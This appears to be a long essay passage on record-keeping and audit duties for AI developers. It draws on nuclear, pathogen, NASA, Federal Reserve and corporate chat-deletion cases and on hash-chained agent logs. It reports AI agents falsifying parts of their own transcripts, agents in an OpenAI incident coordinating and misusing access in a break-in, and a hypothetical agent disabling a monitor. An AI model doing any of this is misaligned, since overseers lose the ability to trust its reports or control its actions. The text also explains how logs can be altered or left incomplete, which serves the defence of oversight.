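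In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The previous autumn, the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had persuaded the NRC to let it keep running for several more weeks, partly by making false claims about earlier inspections. FirstEnergy later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the agency, and paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. Juries convicted a manager and an engineer. The written statements helped to hold people accountable, but only after the danger had passed.

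### Counting vials of dangerous pathogens

American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus, must register with the Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the program. The record-keeping rule for human pathogens is 42 CFR 73.17.

A laboratory must keep an accurate, current inventory of every listed pathogen in long-term storage. For each one, the inventory must show the name and strain, how many containers came from outside, when and from whom they came, and which freezer they are in. Whenever someone takes a container out, the laboratory must record who took it, when and why, and who returned it. It must also keep a list of everyone the government has approved for access, and record who enters each room where the pathogens are present, the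 date and time, and the name of any escort. If the numbers don't match, someone must explain why in writing.

The laboratory must keep all of this for three years, in a system with controlled access that lets others verify that the records are authentic. It must also hand over related material on request, such as notebooks and safety committee minutes.

These records mainly track custody. They would show that a researcher took a vial on Tuesday for an infection study, but not who told her to run it or whether anyone objected. Decisions appear elsewhere, since a separate section requires government approval for certain experiments, such as deliberately giving some pathogens resistance to a useful drug. Safety committee minutes may show what members argued about.

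Inspectors can arrive without notice and copy any relevant record. They count vials against the inventory, check entry records against the list of approved people, and talk to staff. The programme can suspend a laboratory's registration, which stops its work with listed pathogens. The statute also allows civil penalties of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution, before adjustment for inflation.

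The system worked at Texas A&M University, but only after outside pressure. A worker there caught brucellosis from a listed bacterium in 2006, and the university failed to report it. It reported the infection in 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a small campaign group, had used public-records requests to ask about infections. The CDC then suspended the university's work with listed pathogens, and its inspectors found further violations. Texas A&M agreed in 2008 to pay $1 million. Public-records laws don't cover private AI companies, so nobody could have used them to make the same request of one.

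Inventories can be badly wrong for years. In 2009 the US Army's infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick suspended most of its work with listed pathogens to count its stocks, and found more than 9,000 vials, some decades old, that were not in its database. The count corrected the records, but there was no sign that the errors had led to an accident or theft, so this case too is evidence about compliance.

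Experts and laboratory staff told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that inspectors spent so long counting vials and reading inventories that they had less time for other safety and security matters. Some thought the counting did little to prevent theft, according to the office's 2017 review, *High-Containment Laboratories*, because a thief could take a tiny sample, grow more elsewhere and leave the vial in place. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, can also be copied without removing the original. A record of who accessed the models and who allowed it would therefore be more useful to an AI inspector than an inventory of them.

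### The night before Challenger

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued that NASA should not launch Challenger the next morning because freezing weather was forecast. Rubber O-rings sealed the booster joints, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly to hold back the hot gas. The presidential commission chaired by William Rogers described what followed in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986).

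Thiokol held a teleconference that evening with NASA staff at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, and at the launch site in Florida. The engineers sent charts, and Thiokol recommended in writing against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. Joe Kilminster, a Thiokol vice-president, supported the recommendation.

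Marshall's managers challenged the recommendation. George Hardy said he was appalled by it, but that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April.

Thiokol asked for a five-minute private discussion, which lasted about thirty minutes. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went over the evidence again and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers then decided among themselves. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer.

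Kilminster returned to the call and recommended launching. NASA asked for the recommendation in writing, and at 11:45 p.m. he faxed a signed page. In it he acknowledged that the O-rings would be about 20°F colder than on any earlier flight, that they would be harder and take longer to seat, and that more gas might get past the first ring. He then gave reasons for expecting the second ring to hold, and recommended launch.

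Thiokol's recommendation to launch is a fairly good decision record compared with many others. It has a date, an owner, evidence and reasons, some of them unfavourable to the conclusion. But it omits the 53°F limit the company had recommended a few hours earlier, and the engineers who still opposed the launch. A reader who had missed the teleconference would have taken it for the company's settled technical view.

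Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, the NASA official who made the final decision to launch, did not know about the first recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. Stanley Reinartz, the Marshall manager responsible for shuttle projects, told his centre's director, but not Aldrich, about the discussion. He testified that he had seen no clear requirement to tell Aldrich, since everyone responsible had agreed.

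Moore and Aldrich also did not know that Marshall had placed a formal constraint on launching after O-ring damage on a 1985 flight, or that Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. The booster failed and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

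So the objection existed in writing, and NASA had records of the waivers. The failure was in the duty to show them to the person deciding. A rule that only required people to write and keep documents would have helped the commission a great deal, but it would not have protected the crew.

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, disputed part of this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that NASA's managers had broadly followed their own rules, and that years of properly documented reviews had taught them to treat O-ring damage as an acceptable risk. On her account, each signed acceptance made the next one easier. This is a serious objection to the idea that people will grant fewer waivers if they must write them down. A form could reduce the problem by requiring the signatory to list every earlier waiver of the same rule, which would make repeated waivers easier to notice.

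### How NASA records dissent now

The Rogers Commission recommended that NASA record its flight readiness reviews and the meetings of its mission management team. The shuttle Columbia was still lost in 2003, after foam struck its wing during launch. Engineers had wanted photographs of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit. The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003) reproduced an email in which one of them, Rodney Rocha, called the refusal to seek images wrong and bordering on irresponsible. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command.

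NASA's current procedure for that kind of objection is in the 2021 edition of NPR 7120.5, the agency's rules for managing space flight programmes. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or raise a formal dissent. A dissent must concern something important enough for higher managers to review, and the person must specifically ask NASA to record and resolve it.

The two sides then write a joint document setting out the facts they agree on, each position with its reasons and consequences, and what each side recommends. A representative of each view approves it, and it goes to the next level of management, with notice to the level above that. In an urgent case, both sides can present the matter orally, with everyone affected represented, and write it up afterwards. The manager's written decision goes to the dissenter and into the programme's record. A dissenter who is still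 unhappy can appeal, as far as NASA's administrator.

If this procedure had been open to contractor staff, Boisjoly could have used it to insist that his argument reach officials above Marshall in his own words. Its best feature is the joint document, which keeps either side from summarising the other unfairly. Its weakness is that an engineer must still ask for it, and someone like Rocha, who would not even send an email, might not do so.

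NASA also requires several approvals for a decision that leaves some risk to human life. Independent technical staff must agree that the risk is acceptable, the responsible manager must formally accept it, and the people who will face the danger, or their representatives, must consent. An AI company could copy the first two steps but would struggle to obtain consent, since Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI's tests could put it at risk.

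In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Neither appealed, because a crew with a damaged shuttle could have taken shelter on the space station. Griffin publicly accepted responsibility for the decision, and Discovery flew safely in July. The outcome of one flight, good or bad, couldn't prove whether he had decided well, but everyone knew before the launch who had objected, why, and who had made the decision.

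### Comparing the rules

| | Nuclear plant changes | Dangerous pathogens | NASA formal dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A change, test or experiment that affects the plant's safety analysis | Holding, moving or using a listed pathogen; entering the room | A team member asks for a formal review |
| Signatory | Authorised reviewers; a licensed senior operator in an emergency | The user's name for each removal; government approval for restricted experiments | A representative of each side, then the deciding manager |
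| Place for dissent | None required in the evaluation | None required in the inventory; possibly in committee minutes | The joint document |
| Retention | Plant changes until the licence ends; procedures and tests 5 years | 3 years | Part of the programme record, with no separate period in the procedure |
| Inspector | NRC | CDC or Department of Agriculture | NASA's own higher managers |
| Penalty | Fines, orders, loss of the plant's or operator's licence | Fines, suspension or loss of registration | None set by the procedure |

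For an AI company, the most important difference between these systems is what triggers a written record. A nuclear engineer has to write an evaluation even if nobody is worried, whereas NASA's dissent process, like a British ministerial direction, begins only when somebody objects. A rule for AI companies could require an evaluation every time and add a joint statement like NASA's whenever anyone disagreed.

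Penalties are harder to transfer to AI developers. A senior reactor operator can lose a personal licence, and a laboratory can lose its permission to work, so both have something at stake each time they sign. Most AI engineers and their employers hold no such licence or permission, so a developer that failed to keep the record would risk at most a fine, which may be small next to the cost of a delayed release.

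## Keeping logs complete, unaltered and long enough

John Poindexter was able to destroy the only signed copy of a presidential finding because it was in a safe at the National Security Council, where he worked. A record is good evidence of an instruction when it was made at the time the instruction was given, names a person whose identity has been checked, is complete, and is kept by someone other than its subject.

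It is easy to misidentify who did something in software, because several people or programs can use one account. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which a firm's mail system shows that an email came from an AI agent's shared account, but nobody can tell whether the agent or a person sent it. If three managers at an AI company shared an account for approving tests, the log would show only that one of them had approved.

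Zhao also separates integrity from completeness. A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries, and it is complete if every relevant event has an entry. Engineers have good, cheap tools for protecting integrity, but completeness is much harder to achieve.

### A three-entry hash chain

The usual tool for integrity is a hash, a short value that a fixed calculation always produces from the same data. Changing the data almost always changes the hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash is calculated partly from the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry affects the hashes of all the later ones.

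A toy hash chain can be computed by hand. Each entry's hash is the sum of its letters, numbered from A = 1 to Z = 26, plus seven times the previous hash, keeping only the last three digits. Suppose the log of a risky test reads START, STOP, RESTART, and a manager later changes STOP to PAUSE to make the problem look minor. The letters in that entry now add up to 62 instead of 70.

| Entry | Original calculation | Stored hash | Correct hash after the change |
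|---|---|---|---|
| START | 78 + (7 × 0) = 78 | 078 | 078 |
| STOP, changed to PAUSE | 70 + (7 × 78) = 616 | 616 | 608 |
| RESTART | 101 + (7 × 616) = 4,413 | 413 | 357 |

An auditor who repeats the calculation gets a hash of 608 for the second entry, but the log still has 616. If the manager replaces 616 with 608, the mismatch moves to the third entry, whose hash should now be 357 instead of the recorded 413.

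The toy hash is easy to defeat because POTS gives the same total as STOP. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has publicly found two texts with the same hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log for AI agents in which each row stores a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own SHA-256 hash. A checking tool recalculates the chain from the start and reports where it first breaks and whether a row is missing or altered.

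### What the chain cannot detect

The manager could also replace 413 with 357. Every calculation would then work, and only someone who had kept the earlier value could tell that the log was false. The manager could also delete the last entry, RESTART, without leaving a visible gap, because START and STOP still fit together.

An outsider can prevent both tricks by holding the latest hash. The developer could send it to an auditor every hour, and the auditor would learn nothing about the test from the number 413. A timestamping service can also sign the hash with the date and time, which proves that the log existed in that form by then, but not when the events happened. If someone writes up a July decision in October, the October timestamp at least shows that the entry was late.

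A dishonest developer could still keep two chains and show one to its auditor and the other to a regulator. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a defence in which independent witnesses jointly sign each saved hash before anyone accepts it, which makes keeping two chains much harder.

These safeguards don't help if nobody entered the instruction or if the entry was false from the start. If a manager orders a restart by phone and nobody logs it, the chain stays intact but has no record of the order. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly states that its system does not try to guarantee completeness. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) write that a valid signature shows neither that a record includes every relevant fact nor that its claims are true. A signature also doesn't stop anyone from deleting the whole record.

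In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to an agent's harness and made the harness write a false record as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed all 28 records as valid.

### A log that the agent does not write

AI agents have falsified their own records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, in the OpenAI case, agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. A developer should therefore never let an agent keep the only log of its actions or access the log's storage or signing key.

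According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a plain log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. The paper recommends letting only the agent's runtime, the software that runs the agent, write to the log. That would stop tools from altering the log, but the record would still come from a single program. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

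A harness can leave gaps in a record without anyone intending to deceive. In one experiment, SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, dropped material in 19 of 28 runs. For example, when the model sent several tool requests at once, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Everything in the saved record was true, but a reader could not tell that something was missing.

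Their remedy is to have a separate process write a second log whenever the harness contacts the model or acts on the computer, since the harness can't avoid these two points. An auditor then compares the two logs. An entry found only in the second log was omitted from the harness's log, while an entry found only in the harness's log was probably invented or altered.

In a test with rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. Human readers, working without a second log on a different set of records, recognised 37 per cent of the altered records by majority vote and wrongly suspected 10 per cent of the genuine ones. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, whereas OpenAI's agents were active for days, so the method may not work as well on an incident of that size.

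Whoever runs the second log could rewrite it too. Dai and colleagues checked for this by retrieving the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in that test, which matched the second log exactly. OpenAI can't use this check when it tests its own models, because it is the provider. A frontier developer therefore needs someone outside the company to hold at least the hashes of its logs.

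Zhao shows how separate records can settle a claim such as "a person approves every external email". In the invented case, the agent, an approval server and the mail system each keep their own log. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm, but the approval server's log has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, that one email disproves the claim. For another email, the server's log was lost in a storage migration, so the auditor has to report that nobody can determine whether a person approved it.

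The same method would work for a claim that a named manager approves every test run done without safeguards. One unapproved run would disprove the claim, but confirming it would require a full list of runs from a system the testing team does not control, such as the software that allocates computing power.

### What an agent's log should contain

An investigator needs enough material to reconstruct what an agent was told, what it did and what it could see. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers keep complete inputs and outputs by default. These include the system prompt, the user's prompts, any web pages or files the agent read, its written reasoning, and its replies and actions. The log also needs timestamps, the exact model version and the settings needed to rerun the task. Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written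 reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

Agents now give instructions as well as receive them. When one agent asks another to delete a file, for example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging the first agent's verified identity, the task, the authorisation used, the time and the outcome. A record of the last step is not enough for longer chains of delegation, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires every record to include the full chain.

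Suppose a manager tells a planning agent to halve the time a test takes. The planning agent tells a second agent to skip slow checks, and the second agent switches off a monitor. Only a log of the full chain would show that a person had asked for speed and where that request became an instruction to drop a safeguard.

Records of human approvals need more detail than a name and a time. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) would also make companies record rejected approvals and exceptions to policy, which most easily go missing. Its sample approval identifies the person, the agent and the version of the policy in force, and includes a hash of the item approved. If someone changed a test's settings after a manager approved them, the new settings would have a different hash and the old approval would no longer match. However, Zhao points out that no approval record shows what the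 approver understood.

Companies usually have to assemble this information from several systems. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) compares the logs of a gateway, through which an agent's requests pass to a model, with the transcripts the agent saves. Only the gateway's logs show which model actually answered, only the transcripts show what the task was, and neither shows whether anyone accepted the finished work. The logs and transcripts need a shared task number so that an investigator can match them, and the decision record should include it too.

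Kainan and Hershman propose a signed summary that links all of an agent's sessions to the result they produced, such as a change to a program. The summary must name an accountable owner and may name a reviewer. If the summary is missing or fails a check, the company's software blocks the change from going live. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which makes the Artifactory software that OpenAI's agents misused, and they report no results from using the system. The block is still a good idea because it gives engineers a reason to complete the record before they need it.

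### Choosing how long to keep records

The retention period should be based on how long harm is likely to take to appear. OpenAI's agents began leaving each other notes in mid-May 2026, and the company worked out its part in the Hugging Face break-in about nine weeks later. Other harms could take years to appear. A bad training decision may affect a model for as long as anyone uses it, and a thief who copies a model's weights can wait before using them.

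The company then has to add the limitation period, the time the law allows for bringing a case. Federal prosecutors in the United States generally have five years to charge a crime, under 18 U.S.C. 3282. In England, a person whose property is damaged by negligence generally has six years to sue, under the Limitation Act 1980.

Suppose a developer approves a model in 2027 and withdraws it in 2029, and the model's faulty code damages a customer's systems in 2030. Under the English rule, the customer could sue until 2036. If the developer kept approvals for five years from the date of the decision, it would discard this one in 2032. Keeping it until five years after withdrawal, the period Illinois sets for audit reports, would preserve it only until 2034. The developer would need to keep this approval for seven years after withdrawal to cover the whole period in which the customer could sue.

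Breach risk is the main argument for shorter retention periods. An agent's transcripts can contain customers' personal details, passwords and working methods for breaking into computers, and the longer a developer keeps them, the more a thief can steal. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends records that are "tamper-evident enough for audit and minimal enough for privacy", with different retention periods and access for different readers.

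Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep logs for a default period, extend it when an incident needs investigation, and set longer periods for agents doing riskier work. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies. Thirty days may be reasonable for a customer's private conversations, but it looks much too short for a developer's own tests of dangerous models, which involve less personal information and can do more damage.

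### What storage would cost

Agent logs contain less new text than their total size suggests, because an agent sends most of its earlier conversation back to the model at every step. *TraceLab* (2026) collected logs from two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, that contained 54.90 billion input tokens. At most 2.34 billion of those tokens, about 4.3 per cent, were new text.

Suppose a developer's internal agents process 1 trillion input tokens a day, and their output is as large as the new part of the input. The storage price below is also an assumption.

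| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| New input, 4.3% of 1 trillion tokens | 43 billion tokens a day |
| Add the same amount of output | 86 billion tokens a day |
| Multiply by 4 characters per token, at 1 byte each | 344 gigabytes a day |
| Add a second log 2.78 times as large | 1.3 terabytes a day |
| Keep everything for five years | About 2,400 terabytes |
| Pay $20 per terabyte per month | About $580,000 a year |

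The four-character figure is a rule of thumb that *NatureBench* (2026) uses for English text. The size of the second log comes from Dai and colleagues, who calculate that a more efficient version would need only 1.08 times the space of the original. The estimate leaves out images and backup copies. Saving the repeated text would raise the cost to about $7 million a year.

Reading the logs may cost more than keeping them. METR estimates that it used roughly $400,000 worth of AI model access to investigate one incident, because the transcripts were too long for its staff to read themselves.

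Decision records take up almost no space. If staff wrote 1,000 a day, each 5,000 characters long, five years of them would come to about 9 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick, so storage costs don't justify discarding them. A developer could reasonably keep decision records for a decade and delete routine transcripts much sooner.

### Deletion schedules and legal holds

A deletion schedule sets out when each type of record will be destroyed and who can delay its destruction. Without one, staff delete records when it suits them, and an innocent deletion during an investigation looks like a cover-up.

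Deleting rows from a hash chain would normally break it. The log in *aiAuthZ* avoids this by erasing the encrypted contents of old rows but keeping the rows, their hashes and the outcome of each decision. This suits routine transcripts but would suit decision records poorly, because it would preserve the fact that someone approved a restart while destroying their reasons. The hash could be used to verify a surviving copy of those reasons, but not to recover them if every copy were lost.

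A legal hold is an order to stop routine deletion of anything relevant to an expected lawsuit or investigation. In American federal courts, the duty to preserve generally begins when an organisation can reasonably anticipate litigation, which may be well before anyone sues. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can act if a party loses irreplaceable electronic information because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it. The harshest penalties require a finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of the information.

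The OpenAI case shows how much depends on the default retention period. If staff messages there had been deleted automatically after 30 days, a message sent on 26 May about the first sighting of the message board would have disappeared on 25 June, two days before the monitoring alert. The advice of 27 June would have disappeared on 27 July, so the letter that state attorneys general had sent by early August would have come too late to preserve either. A hold on 20 July, when OpenAI realised that its agents were probably involved, would have saved the June advice, but only a longer default period would have saved the May message.

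A court can also override a deletion schedule, as one did when it ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations.

### Why chat needs its own rules

Chat applications often have their own deletion settings, and some let each user choose a timer. A company can suspend email deletion but forget that its engineers discuss the same incident in an app that erases messages after a week. Messages on a personal phone may never reach the company's systems. Courts have dealt with companies whose chats kept disappearing during litigation.

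Chat archives can also miss decisions. If an engineer asks "OK to resume?" and a manager replies with a thumbs-up reaction, the approval is lost if the company's export leaves out reactions.

A usable rule would list the applications in which staff may give safety-relevant instructions and require automatic deletion to be turned off in them. Anyone who gives such an instruction elsewhere would have to copy it into the decision record the same day. A legal hold should name the chat applications and personal phones it covers, because an engineer told to "preserve all documents" may not think to turn off automatic message deletion on their phone.

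## How people behave when their words are recorded

A manager who has to write down every approval may think harder before giving one, as supporters of recording duties expect. The manager may also use the phone to avoid leaving a record, as critics expect, or stop suggesting ideas that could look foolish later. The best natural experiment comes from the US Federal Reserve, whose policymakers learned unexpectedly in 1993 that the public would one day read what they had said in private.

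### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets American interest rates. Its 19 members are seven governors based in Washington and the presidents of twelve regional banks. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Before reusing the tapes, they typed out and archived a nearly verbatim copy. Members believed that staff simply erased the tapes.

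Most members learned about these copies in October 1993, when a congressman was pressing the Federal Reserve (the Fed) to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts and later extended the policy to new ones, each with a five-year delay. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had argued that releasing transcripts would make the meetings "nearly unproductive", according to LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017).

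In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Meade and Stasavage tested whether he was right. They used a dataset for which Ellen Meade had read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and coded whether each member spoke for or against Greenspan's proposed interest rate. Members were less likely to voice disagreement after 1993. According to the researchers' VoxEU summary, the drop remained after they allowed for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts.

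The committee had always published its votes, so Meade and Stasavage reasoned that the new policy should not have affected how members voted. Raw counts from the same dataset cast some doubt on that. *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) compared 32 meetings before the change with 32 after it, leaving out 1993. The figures for presidents below are the totals minus the figures for governors.

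| Voting members only | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions counted | 325 | 320 |
| Spoken disagreements with Greenspan | 48 | 27 |
| – by governors | 17 | 5 |
| – by regional presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Formal votes against | 35 | 13 |

Spoken disagreement fell by 44 per cent and formal dissent by 63 per cent. Votes were public throughout, so something besides the transcripts probably made the committee more agreeable in those years. Members who had kept quiet in the discussion may also have felt awkward about voting no at the end of it. Swank and colleagues thought monetary policy decisions had not become easier. They noted that the committee departed from its own earlier signals at eight meetings in the later period and only five in the earlier one, but that is a weak measure of how hard the decisions were.

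### More preparation, less argument

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for benefits of publication as well as drawbacks. They expected publication to make members who care about their reputations prepare more ("discipline") and avoid standing out ("conformity").

The structure of the meetings helped separate the two. Members first described the economy, mostly from material they had prepared over several weeks. Greenspan then proposed a policy and the others reacted, which gave them more opportunity to conform. The researchers used an algorithm to sort the words from both discussions into 40 topics, and compared four years of meetings before the change with four years after it.

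In the policy discussion, the average member spoke 30 per cent more words but made 16 per cent fewer separate statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions. Members also used 45 per cent more numbers. They were reading out longer, more technical speeches and talking to each other less.

A simple comparison of before and after can mislead. The economy changed, for instance, and the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts, which might have removed short interjections. So the researchers compared newcomers with veterans in the same meetings, on the theory that newcomers have more of a reputation to build. Their equation was:

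yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + η·Expᵢₜ + φ·(Dₜ × Expᵢₜ) + εᵢₜ

Here y is a feature of how member i spoke at meeting t, such as how many numbers they used. The term α covers the member's usual habits, and δ covers anything that affected everyone at that meeting, such as a recession. Exp is the member's years of experience at the Fed, and η is its ordinary effect. D is 0 before November 1993 and 1 afterwards, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. The researchers wanted to estimate φ, which measures how much the effect of a year's experience changed once members expected publication.

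For numbers used in the economic discussion, φ was −0.21. Newcomers' use of numbers therefore rose by 4.2 per meeting relative to that of veterans with 20 more years of experience (20 × 0.21), which is about half the average of 8.32 before the change. Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics in that discussion, which suggests that they had prepared more.

Newcomers became more timid in the policy discussion. Relative to veterans, they made 34 per cent fewer statements and asked 52 per cent fewer questions. They kept to fewer topics, and their estimated probability of not dissenting rose by 3.5 per cent. The last result is fragile. It lost statistical significance when the researchers used 70 topics instead of 40, and they found no significant effect when they used Meade's hand-coded dissents in the same equation.

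To weigh preparation against conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured influence by whether other members later took up a newcomer's topics. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan from one meeting to the next rose by 1.6 to 12.4 per cent, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. They concluded that the gain in preparation probably outweighed the loss in candour. But a colleague can take up someone's topic without learning anything from it, and the researchers acknowledge that their findings don't show that monetary policy improved.

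*Reading the Room with AI* (2026) uses what committee members said to build an index of hidden dissent, then tests whether the index predicts economic growth. The index had no relation to later growth in 15-year periods ending before 1994, and a positive relation in those ending between 2005 and 2013. The paper presents this as support for Hansen and colleagues. But in a version of the index built from the published minutes, the relation turned negative and very imprecise once the period included the pandemic.

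### Meetings before the meeting

Greenspan had also predicted that publication would push members into private talks beforehand, so that they arrived with their positions settled. Swank and colleagues think this happened. They quote Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, who wrote that Greenspan used to visit governors before meetings to explain where he was leaning. Later the governors discussed policy at their own board meeting the day before, which Meyer described as a much truer exchange of ideas than the FOMC meeting.

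Regional presidents did not attend those board discussions, and their spoken disagreement fell by only 29 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for governors. This is what one would expect if the governors had moved their arguments into those discussions. It isn't proof, because Meyer joined the Fed after the change and couldn't compare the discussions with earlier practice.

Private meetings can't fully explain these findings either. When Hansen and colleagues removed every governor except Greenspan from their data, their main results became stronger. The reserve bank presidents who remained had no board meeting to move their arguments to, yet the newcomers among them still prepared more and engaged less.

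### The tape was always running

In 1993, Fed policymakers learned that the Fed had kept their recorded words and that the public would read them, with names attached. This changed their beliefs about the other two duties. People often cite the case as evidence about recording, but recording did not change, and members knew about the tape recorder both before and after 1993.

The study therefore can't show what happens when a company starts writing down decisions for the first time, or how people behave when only a confidential auditor will read the record. A smaller audience with a duty of secrecy seems likely to cause less conformity, but the Fed's case provides no evidence of this, since its transcripts went from having no outside readers to being available to anyone.

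The Bank of England has tried to keep the benefits of recording without the drawbacks. Hansen and colleagues describe an informal norm there, under which policymakers argue freely on the first day of a meeting and read prepared explanations on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, eight years after each meeting. An AI company could similarly leave its engineers' brainstorming about a strange alert out of the decision record, but require whoever lets the run continue to write down the decision and the reasons.

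### Bankers and their phones

American securities firms have long been required to keep business messages, but for years many failed to do so. Their employees discussed business on WhatsApp and in personal text messages, which the firms' archives could not capture. Regulators call these off-channel communications.

In December 2021, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, brought a case against JPMorgan, the first in a long series. The bank paid the SEC and a second regulator $200 million in total, roughly a day and a half of its profit of about $48 billion that year. The SEC found that managing directors and senior supervisors, who were supposed to enforce the rule, had themselves used personal devices for business.

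Sixteen firms paid a combined $1.1 billion in 2022, including $125 million each from Barclays, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and UBS, according to Finance Magnates. In 2024, two smaller brokers, Raymond James and RBC Capital Markets, agreed to pay $50 million and $45 million respectively, according to The Bond Buyer's *SEC's Atkins criticizes off-channel comms enforcement* (2026). In another round, twelve firms paid a combined $63.1 million, according to Private Equity Law Report's *SEC Fines 12 Firms $63.1 Million in New Off‑Channel Communications Settlements*.

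The SEC (2026) counts 95 such actions since its 2022 fiscal year, with penalties of $2.3 billion, an average of about $24 million. When it published those figures, the commission, under its new chairman, Paul Atkins, said that the cases had identified no direct harm to investors, misread the law and wasted resources. In May 2026 Atkins called the campaign "exactly how regulators should not act". By the end of 2025, however, the commission had refused to give several firms that settled early the easier terms that later firms got, according to Holland & Knight (2025).

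The campaign may still have changed behaviour. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* reported that it had increased firms' efforts to comply. Atkins could accept that and still object, because better archives don't necessarily make investors safer.

These cases show that employees will bypass a recording system on a large scale, even in an industry with compliance departments and decades of practice. They leave open whether the duty to record led people to move candid conversations off the record, because a firm can break the rule without anyone wanting to hide anything. This can happen when a banker replies to a client's text. An AI engineer could break a similar rule by taking a call at home about a runaway test.

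### Google's disappearing chats

Google employees sometimes avoided the record on purpose. The company's internal chat program let them turn message history off, in which case it deleted messages after 24 hours. After Epic Games sued Google over its app store in 2020, Google put several hundred employees under a legal hold but left each of them to decide which chats were relevant and to turn history on for those.

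Judge James Donato ruled in March 2023 that Google had failed in its duty to preserve evidence and had intended to keep employees' chats out of the litigation. Google could have preserved the messages centrally but chose not to. Donato had seen chats in which employees asked each other to turn history off before discussing sensitive topics. In one from 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked for a group's history to be turned off, then apparently tried to delete the request.

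Donato ordered Google to pay the other side's legal costs on the issue. At the trial he told the jurors they could, but did not have to, infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google's case. The jury found for Epic in December 2023, though nobody outside it knows how much the missing chats influenced the verdict. An appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025.

The US Justice Department complained of the same deletions in two other cases against Google, but neither judge imposed a sanction. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. He wrote that he was taken aback by how far the company had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail, but he declined to punish it because a sanction would not have changed his conclusion. Judge Leonie Brinkema, who ruled against Google over advertising technology in April 2025, thought its conduct might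 well deserve a sanction but did not find it necessary to impose one.

Both judges chose not to penalize Google for the deletions because the surviving evidence was enough to find against it. This creates a poor incentive, because a company that deletes more thoroughly might leave too little evidence for a court to find against it. Its opponent would then have to prove intent without the messages that could show it.

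Mehta also described how Google trained its staff to avoid phrases such as "market share". Employees had therefore written some of the surviving messages knowing that a judge might read them. An AI company could similarly preserve every chat but teach its engineers never to type the word "dangerous". Requiring specific facts would make that harder, since a question about which checks the engineer ran leaves less room for careful phrasing than a request for a general opinion.

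### Freedom of information in Britain

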